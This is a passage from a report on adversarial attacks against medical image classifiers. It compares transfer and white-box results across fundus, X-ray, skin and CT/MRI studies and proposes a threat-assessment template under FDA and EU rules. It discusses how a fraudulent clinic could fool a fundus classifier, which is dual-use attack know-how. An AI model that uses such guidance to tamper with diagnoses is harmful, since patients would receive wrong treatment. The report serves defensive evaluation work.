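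Malik and colleagues also tested SAM-Med3D, a large model trained on many segmentation datasets. Pixel attacks didn't transfer to it, and VAFA did less damage than it did to the other models. They attribute this to its large-scale training, but its training data also differed from the surrogates', which alone could have weakened the attack. They tested SAM-Med3D only with transfer attacks, so the study doesn't show whether it would resist an attacker who has its weights.

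### LatAtk on skin and retinal images

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared dermoscopy images with fundus photographs using the same four networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. The dermoscopy images covered seven diagnoses, and the fundus photographs covered five grades of retinopathy.

LatAtk changes only the area that one network marks as the lesion. A second network, the generator, is trained to produce a perturbation that raises the surrogate's classification loss, shifts the regions the surrogate relies on, and preserves the image's fine texture. Li and colleagues describe training the first network on skin images only, so it is unclear what it would mark in a retinal image.

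The table gives success rates in percent for each target, averaged over the three other networks as surrogates.

| Target | Clean error: skin / fundus | PGD: skin / fundus | LatAtk: skin / fundus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 18.2 / 84.1 | 50.5 / 87.4 |
| ResNet50 | 11.1 / 12.8 | 26.0 / 80.4 | 69.4 / 91.3 |
| DenseNet | 8.9 / 18.3 | 25.9 / 72.1 | 58.6 / 90.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 9.9 / 18.0 | 23.8 / 84.3 | 49.1 / 90.5 |

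Both attacks were far more successful on fundus photographs than on skin images. The success rates cover only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack, but they can include images that the target already misclassified. These existing errors averaged about 11% on skin images and 16% on fundus photographs, a difference much too small to explain the 57-point gap under PGD.

The number of classes doesn't explain the higher transfer rates on fundus photographs either. Li and colleagues regrouped each dataset into two classes and ran the attacks again. On skin images, LatAtk's average success rate fell from 57% to 38%, while PGD's rose from 23% to 34%. Both attacks still succeeded far more often on fundus photographs, at 87% for LatAtk and 76% for PGD.

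Other problems make the exact rates unreliable. Li and colleagues give the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which on a scale from 0 to 1 are about 3 and 26 grey levels. They also report no results for control noise. In Bortsova and colleagues' six-budget experiment, shuffled FGSM noise at the largest budget (about 8 grey levels) lowered the AUC much more on fundus photographs than on chest X-rays. If Li and colleagues used the larger limit, ordinary image damage could account for a good part of the fundus rates.

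Some of the baseline results also look wrong. For the seven skin diagnoses, VMI-FGSM fooled ResNet50 on exactly 57.81% of images with each of three surrogates (VGG16, DenseNet and Inception-v3), which should almost never happen. The attacks may not have used the same images. Every FGSM and PGD rate in that experiment is a multiple of 1/192, while every rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older optimisation method, is a multiple of 1/1,504. The validation set contained 194 images and the test set 1,512, so keeping only full batches of 32 would leave 192 and 1,504.

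Li and colleagues say they also use the success rate to measure white-box strength, but their results tables have no rows where the surrogate and target are the same network. They therefore report no transfer gap for either imaging type.

### An attack without a surrogate

Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, proposed an attack that needs neither a model nor queries. It represents the image as numbers called moments, with low-order moments capturing broad structure and high-order ones fine detail. It then discards every moment above a chosen order and rebuilds the image from the rest.

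Maliamanis and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but it uses no surrogate, so it isn't a transfer attack. Its effect is closer to that of a compression filter. The results are still useful here because they show how much accuracy a model can lose to image changes that weren't computed against it.

The researchers tested five networks on chest X-rays with three diagnoses and on histopathology images with four. The same cut-off order isn't comparable across the two datasets because the original X-rays measure 299 × 299 pixels and the histopathology images 2,048 × 1,536. Comparing images with about the same structural similarity to the originals is fairer. At a structural similarity of 82% to 83%, average accuracy fell from 97% to 46% on X-rays but only from 77% to 67% on histopathology images.

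The histopathology test set had only 60 images, so one image changes a network's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. One network scored slightly higher after this attack than before it. The difference between the imaging types is probably real in this experiment, but its size is uncertain.

For comparison, Maliamanis and colleagues computed FGSM and PGD on a surrogate trained on an unrelated dataset. On a third task, outlining cell nuclei, they measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. PGD barely changed the results at any budget, lowering IoU from 75.2% to about 74.1%, while the moment attack lowered it to 57.6% at its strongest setting. If a surrogate-based attack does less damage than discarding fine detail, the attacker has gained little useful information from the surrogate.

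### Different systems for the same images

*Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of retinopathy software on the same type of image. One is an image-based network that diagnoses directly from the photograph, and the other is a lesion-based system that combines the outputs of several networks that find different kinds of damage.

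*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) reports that Shah and colleagues computed an iterative FGSM attack on one image-based network and transferred it to a second image-based network and a lesion-based system. Accuracy fell by 45% for the second network and by 0.6% for the lesion-based system. System design therefore made a larger difference within one imaging type than most studies find between imaging types.

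The result doesn't show that lesion-based systems are robust in general. The surrogate had the same overall design as the image-based target, so it matched that target much better than the lesion-based one. An attacker who expected a lesion-based system could train lesion detectors as surrogates. Three of the nine authors worked for IDx, which develops retinal diagnosis software. This is another reason to repeat the experiment independently.

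On chest X-rays, *State-of-the-art segmentation network fooled to segment a heart symbol* (2021) describes a white-box attack that made a network outline the heart as a heart symbol. With ε = 0.02, a white-box attack could reduce overlap with the correct outlines to almost zero. Attacks from a surrogate trained on a different subset of the images were much less effective, but the two training sets shared 77 of 100 images. The transfer results therefore apply to an attacker who already has most of the target's training data, and an outsider would probably do worse.

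### The studies side by side

A slash separates results for different imaging types or systems, in the order given in the second column.

| Study | Images and task | What target and surrogate shared | White-box result | Transfer result | Metric | Can it rank imaging types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Fundus / chest X-ray / dermoscopy, classification | Architecture, and very probably pretraining and training images | 100 / 100 / 100 | About 100 / 84 / 57 | Conditional success (%), PGD | Yes |
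| Bortsova and colleagues | Fundus / chest X-ray / lymph nodes, classification | Architecture, pretraining and training images | Not tested | 0.94 to 0.00 / 0.78 to 0.31 / 0.87 to 0.61 | AUC before and after, FGSM and PGD | Yes, but gives no transfer gap |
| Li and colleagues | Fundus / dermoscopy, classification | Pretraining and dataset | Not reported | 80 / 23 | Success including clean errors (%), PGD | Only roughly, because the budget is unclear |
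| Malik and colleagues | BTCV / AbdomenCT-1k / heart MRI / head and neck CT/PET, segmentation | Training images | 41 / 48 / 62 / 39 | 3 / 5 / 4 / 12 | Dice points lost, PGD | No, the order changes with the attack |
| Maliamanis and colleagues | Chest X-ray / histopathology, classification | No surrogate | None | None (the moment attack cost 51 / 10) | Accuracy points lost | No, not a transfer attack |
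| Shah and colleagues | Fundus, image-based / lesion-based system | Image-based design / little | Not reported | 45 / 0.6 | Fall in accuracy (%), iterative FGSM | No, one imaging type |
| *State-of-the-art segmentation network fooled to segment a heart symbol* | Chest X-ray, segmentation | 77 of 100 training images | Almost zero | Much weaker attack | IoU | No, one imaging type |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Pathology, skin, retina and chest X-ray, classification | ImageNet pretraining and network family | 79.6 to 99.5 | 52.8 to 95.4 | Raw error (%), convolutional networks | No, the networks had no medical training |

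The numbers in different rows are not comparable, because a loss of 12 Dice points cannot be converted into a conditional success rate, and even the rows that report percentages use different denominators and budgets. The rows can show only whether the same order appears within several studies.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* also lists its retinal dataset, RetinaMNIST, as greyscale cross-sectional scans, but the dataset consists of colour fundus photographs. A reader who used its labels would assign the retinal results to the wrong imaging type.

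### Fundus photographs first, with conditions

Fundus photographs were the most vulnerable to transfer attacks in all three studies that can support a ranking. Finlayson compared them with chest X-rays and dermoscopy images, Bortsova with chest X-rays and lymph node patches, and Li with dermoscopy images. Finlayson and Bortsova used fundus photographs from the same Kaggle collection, but Li used photographs from an Indian eye hospital, so the pattern appears in two separate datasets.

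The ranking applies to image classifiers that start from ImageNet weights and are attacked with small pixel changes. When Bortsova and colleagues trained the models from random weights, attacks transferred between models of the same architecture lowered the AUC slightly more on lymph node patches than on fundus photographs, which again suggests that the fundus classifiers rely on public pretraining. The ranking also depends on the type of attack, because Finlayson's transferred patch left fewer dermoscopy images correctly classified than fundus photographs.

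The evidence doesn't support ranking the other imaging types. Chest X-rays were more vulnerable than dermoscopy images to Finlayson's transferred PGD attack but less vulnerable to the transferred adversarial patch. They were more vulnerable than lymph node images when Bortsova's models were pretrained, but less vulnerable when training started from random weights. For CT and MRI, the comparable results cover only segmentation, where head and neck scans were the most vulnerable under one attack and the least vulnerable under another.

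## Writing the threat assessment

An attack success rate of 57% gives a hospital little to act on by itself. The hospital also needs to know which attackers could reach that rate and how a wrong answer would affect its patients. A threat assessment combines the measurements with this information.

### Worst case and realistic estimate

Bortsova and colleagues end their paper with recommendations for evaluating medical systems. They start from the general recommendations of Carlini and colleagues, who advise researchers to state a threat model, adapt the attack to the target, try several kinds of attack, check the results for errors and report every setting. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no published robustness study of medical imaging that had stated a threat model, and many of the studies had not tuned their attacks.

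They add two recommendations of their own. The first is to set the perturbation budget for each imaging type by a stated criterion, such as visibility, and to print full-size or enlarged images so readers can judge visibility themselves. The second is to list the design choices that the target and surrogate share, and measure the effect of changing each one. Besides pretraining, training data and architecture, they suggest varying regularization (techniques such as weight decay that restrict what a network can learn) and skip connections, which earlier research had linked to greater vulnerability.

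Carlini's list aims to find the limit of a model's robustness and Bortsova's aims to give a realistic estimate, so an assessment should word the two kinds of result differently. If a white-box attack fools a model on 80% of images, the assessment can say "at least 80% of images are vulnerable", because a better attack might fool the model on more. If a transfer attack fools it on 50%, the assessment should say "about 50% for an attacker with the resources assumed in the test". The 50% is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because a real attacker's surrogate may match the target better or worse than the evaluator's did.

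The lists also conflict over publication. Carlini and colleagues want a full description of every attack. Bortsova and colleagues advise against publishing the attacks and their settings when a company or its contractor evaluates a closed product. A vendor can satisfy both by giving regulators and customers the full description under a confidentiality agreement and publishing a shorter one. The shorter one should still state the perturbation budget.

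### A template

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Product and use | What the software decides, who sees the image and who acts on the output |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, what they can change, what they know and how many attempts they get |
| Testers | Who ran the tests, when, on which model version, and whether they work for the vendor |
| Clean performance and controls | Accuracy for each class, AUC, the result at ε = 0 and the result with control noise |
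| Budget and visibility | ε in grey levels, the reason for choosing it, who judged visibility, and full-size examples |
| White-box result | Conditional success on the target itself at several budgets, labelled as the worst case found so far |
| Transfer results | One row for each combination of surrogate, target and attack, with what the models share and the spread over random seeds |
| Query result | Success within a stated number of queries and what each query returns, or the reason why queries are impossible |
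| Not tested | Attackers, attacks, image sources and defences that the tests left out |
| Conclusion | What each attacker could do now, and which events would change the answer |

The threat model that Bortsova and colleagues wrote for their experiments is a good starting point. The attacker wants any wrong classification, can only make subtle changes to the input after training, and can't query the target. The attacker never has the target's weights and, across the experiments, lacks different combinations of its pretraining, training data and architecture. A product assessment also has to say who the attacker is and how often they can try, which a study of research models can leave out.

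The row on testers follows the US FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). For penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a product, the FDA asks how independent and expert the testers were, what they covered, how long they took and which methods they used. It also recommends repeating security tests regularly after release, for example every year. A retrained classifier is a new target, so its white-box and transfer results have to be measured again.

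An entry under "not tested" is most useful if it includes the direction in which the omission probably biases the result. An evaluator who used only FGSM and PGD has probably underestimated transfer, because stronger attacks exist. One who trained the surrogate on images from the target's own hospital has probably overestimated what an outsider could do. Many vendors will be able to test a surrogate trained on another hospital's images. FDA advises in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that test images generally come from different sites than the development images. A vendor that follows this advice has images from a second hospital and can train a surrogate on some of them, as long as it keeps those patients out of the attack test.

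### Why a success rate is not a risk

By Bortsova and colleagues' criteria, a product needs special protection only if its users have both a motive to manipulate the output and a way to alter the input unnoticed. If users lack either one, they may pose little danger even when the attack has a very high success rate.

Money is the most obvious motive. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error consume 6.19% of health spending worldwide, or about $455 billion a year at 2013 levels. The estimate includes honest mistakes and isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with images, but it suggests that some people in healthcare would want to.

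The FDA recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an adversary on the network can alter, drop and replay data. A hospital firewall is therefore not a good reason for a vendor to skip the attack tests. If the scanner digitally signed each image, the software could detect changes made on the network, but not a patch on the lens or a change made by someone who controls the scanner.

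Human review can matter more than an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack makes one product give wrong outputs on 90% of images, but a radiologist reads every image and corrects 95% of those outputs. Only 4.5% of the attacked images then lead to a wrong decision. Against a second product, the attack succeeds on 20% of images, but nobody checks the outputs, so all 20% lead to wrong decisions, more than four times the first product's rate.

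The 95% in this example would have to come from a reader study in which radiologists see the software's wrong answer next to the image, because they may defer to the software. The clinician readings that Pal and colleagues collected can't be used for this figure because they show whether an X-ray's content stayed the same, not whether a reader would overrule the software. In its draft on AI-enabled devices, FDA warns that users may be less likely to notice changes in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process with little human involvement.

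The harm also depends on how many patients one attack reaches. FDA asks manufacturers to describe separately how a device would withstand an attack that could harm several patients at once. A universal perturbation suits such an attack. If an intruder installed one on a hospital's image server and it worked on 20% of scans, 10,000 scans would produce 2,000 wrong outputs with no further effort from the intruder.

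FDA considers it impossible to calculate the yearly probability of an attack from past incidents or modelling, so a threat assessment that follows its approach does not multiply harm by that probability. It assesses how easily someone could exploit the weakness instead. Attack success rates are evidence of how easy that is, but they don't show how many people will try.

### Twenty attempts at 10%

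A transfer attack that works on one image in ten sounds weak. But some attackers need only one success. A clinic that wants to bill for one unnecessary operation can submit altered images of 20 patients, and its chance of fooling the classifier at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ = 1 − 0.122 = 0.878

or 88%. On average, two of the 20 images would succeed.

This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. That is reasonable if the attacker's own surrogate has a 10% success rate and the images are a random selection from different patients, but not if 10% is an average over surrogates that differ widely. Suppose one surrogate in five resembles the target well enough to fool it on half of all images, and the other four never succeed. The average is still 10%, but an attacker with one surrogate has at most a 20% chance of any success, because success depends mostly on which surrogate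 they trained.

The attacker can recover some of the loss by training five surrogates and using each on four images. If each surrogate independently has a one-in-five chance of being a good match, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁴)⁵ = 0.65

A reader can do this calculation only if the assessment lists the results for each surrogate, because an overall average of 10% is compatible with 88%, 65% and 20%.

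Repeated attempts on the same image are even less independent. If one patient's photograph lies far from the target's decision boundary, 20 versions of it may all fail. In the extreme case, every version works on the same 10% of photographs and none works on the rest, so 20 attempts succeed no more often than one.

The two situations also require different feedback. The clinic with 20 patients can submit all its images without knowing which will work, and it is paid for those that succeed. An attacker who has to change one particular patient's result needs to see the target's answer to each version before submitting the final one. The second case is a query attack limited to 20 queries, and the evaluator should test it as one.

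Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing each altered image, independently of the others, the probability of noticing at least one of the 20 is 64%. A clinic that fears an investigation might decide that an 88% chance of at least one success isn't worth the risk.

### One particular wrong diagnosis

The clinic also needs the success rate for the right kind of error. Any attack that makes a classifier give a particular wrong diagnosis also counts as causing a wrong diagnosis, so the best possible success rate for a particular wrong diagnosis can't exceed the best possible rate for any wrong diagnosis, and it is usually lower.

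An attack might cause a skin classifier with seven possible diagnoses to make an error on 10% of images. If the errors are spread evenly over the six wrong diagnoses, only 1.7% of images receive the diagnosis the attacker wants. In 20 attempts, the attacker has a 29% chance of getting that diagnosis at least once, compared with an 88% chance of causing at least one error of any kind.

An attack aimed at that diagnosis from the start should do better. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the L2T attack kept about two-thirds of its success rate on a vision transformer when it had to produce one chosen label. If the same ratio held for the skin classifier, the attack would succeed on 6.7% of images and have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The benchmark used everyday photographs with many more labels, so the ratio is only an illustration.

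Counting every error can also make an attack look more harmful than it is. An attack that changes a retinopathy grade from 3 to 4 causes an error, but the software refers the patient either way. However, a clinic that wants to justify surgery may be satisfied with any of several diagnoses. The evaluator should list the outputs that would serve the attacker and count only those as successes.

### Two invented products

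The two products below are invented, but the attack figures come from published experiments. Both vendors fine-tuned a public ImageNet network on about 4,000 private images.

The first product decides from fundus photographs whether patients with diabetes need treatment for retinopathy. The clinic that takes the photographs also provides the treatment, and nobody outside the clinic looks at the photographs. The second product sorts chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads the most suspicious ones first. The radiologist still reads every X-ray.

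| Part | Fundus product | Chest X-ray product |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | A clinic that earns money from false referrals | An intruder on the hospital network who wants to delay urgent cases |
| Clean AUC | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Control noise, on similar models | AUC 0.86 to 0.85 | AUC 0.75 to 0.75 |
| Budget and visibility | 2.55 grey levels, almost imperceptible | 2.55 grey levels, subtle but visible beside the original |
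| White-box | Accuracy 91.0% to 0% | Accuracy 94.9% to 0% |
| Transfer, with the training images: same / different architecture | AUC 0.94 to 0.00 / 0.24 | AUC 0.78 to 0.31 / 0.50 |
| Transfer, with other images: same / different architecture | AUC 0.88 to 0.13 / 0.45 | AUC 0.69 to 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Query | Possible, because the clinic sees each decision, but not tested | 42% to 52% of answers changed, with up to 2 million queries and visible scores |
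| Not tested | False referrals at the product's cut-off, stronger transfer attacks | Attacks on a single finding, stronger transfer attacks |

The white-box figures come from Finlayson and colleagues, the X-ray query figures from Koga and Takemoto, and the other results from Bortsova and colleagues. These figures are for different models, so readers can't calculate a transfer gap from the table. The row for an attacker with the training images is for models trained on ten times as much data as the products were. A real assessment would measure every row on the product itself.

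The white-box row gives the same result for both products, but the transfer rows lead to different conclusions.

The clinic can attack the fundus product now. It needs neither the weights nor the vendor's photographs, and if it guesses the architecture correctly, it can almost reverse the product's ranking. If it guesses wrong, the damage depends heavily on which surrogate it uses, so it would do well to try several. The clinic also controls the images and sees every decision. Keeping the weights secret would barely help, and a signature from a camera the clinic operates would barely help either. It would be better for someone independent to rephotograph a random sample of referred patients before treatment.

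To estimate how much money the clinic could make, the vendor would still have to measure false referrals at the product's cut-off.

For the chest X-ray product, the attacker with other images lowers the AUC by 0.11 in the better case. The product started only 0.19 above chance, so the attack removes more than half of its advantage and leaves the radiologist's list in nearly random order. That is bad for a patient with a collapsed lung, but it isn't much worse than reading X-rays in the order they arrive, and the radiologist would still find the collapsed lung.

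This conclusion holds only while the attacker lacks the training images and the weights. A leak would therefore hurt this vendor much more than the maker of the fundus product. The hospital could limit the harm from an attack by setting a maximum waiting time for every X-ray, whatever its place on the list. If the hospital later used the product to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, it would need a new assessment, because attacks would succeed just as often but do much more harm.

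The untested attack on a single finding could also change the conclusion, because the published figures average over all findings. An intruder who only wanted to hide collapsed lungs could use the whole perturbation budget on that finding and might lower its AUC by much more than 0.11.

### What official texts ask for in late 2026

| Text | Status | What it covers | White-box or transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
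| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Final since 3 February 2026, nonbinding | Unexpected inputs and penetration testing | Specifies neither |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft since January 2025, nonbinding | Names model evasion, which includes adversarial examples | Specifies neither |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not applicable to medical devices until August 2028 | Names adversarial examples | Specifies neither |
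| NIST AI 100-2 | Published in 2025, voluntary | Defines levels of attacker knowledge | Describes both, requires neither |

US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit cybersecurity information. FDA's final guidance explains one way to do this, but makers may choose another. The tests it recommends include "closed box testing", which means scanning software for known vulnerabilities, though the term sounds like a black-box attack on a classifier.

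The guidance gives manufacturers two ways to judge, before a product is on the market, how easily someone could exploit a weakness. They can assume the worst case and add suitable protections, or they can justify a milder assumption for the product's whole lifetime. White-box results fit the first option, and transfer results fit the second. A vendor that relies on a low transfer rate must therefore explain why the weights will stay private for as long as hospitals use the product. This is difficult to argue, since FDA also expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit over time.

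The draft on AI-enabled devices is more specific. It describes attackers who modify inputs to make a model misclassify them, and it suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as protections. FDA asks vendors to explain how their testing addresses such risks. It names penetration testing and fuzz testing (using software to feed a program malformed inputs) as a minimum.

Fuzz testing is a poor substitute for attacking the classifier. An adversarial X-ray is a valid image file with ordinary pixel values, so it would pass a check for malformed data. Random changes rarely produce adversarial examples either, as the control noise in the table above shows. Penetration testers could run gradient attacks, but the draft doesn't call for these, so the vendor should put white-box and transfer tests in the testers' contract.

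The draft would also affect what attackers can learn. FDA wants the confidential submission to describe the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. The evaluator can use this description to train a closely matched surrogate, and so could anyone who stole it. The public summary would give the general type of model, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, and the size and source of the datasets, but not trade secrets. Attackers would want more detail, but the summary would still reveal more than Bortsova and colleagues think vendors should.

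Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finalising the draft a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* already describes a sharp rise in reviewers' cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including some with only a USB port and no internet connection. Its examples concern tampering with training data and access to personal data rather than adversarial images. It also points vendors to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report on the security of machine learning devices.

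Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify an acceptable attack success rate or how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not include the clinic in the fundus example because the clinic is an authorised user.

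Medical device makers have more time to prepare for the EU AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed key obligations for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, gives evaluators and regulators common terms for what an attacker knows, though it sets no tests. Its gray-box category covers every attacker between those with full knowledge and those with little more than query access, so the term can hide important differences. The clinic in the fundus example would be a gray-box attacker whether it knew only the architecture or also had the training images, but the AUC in the fundus experiments was 0.13 in the first case and 0.00 in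 the second. An assessment can use NIST's terms for its headings, but it should still list what the attacker has.
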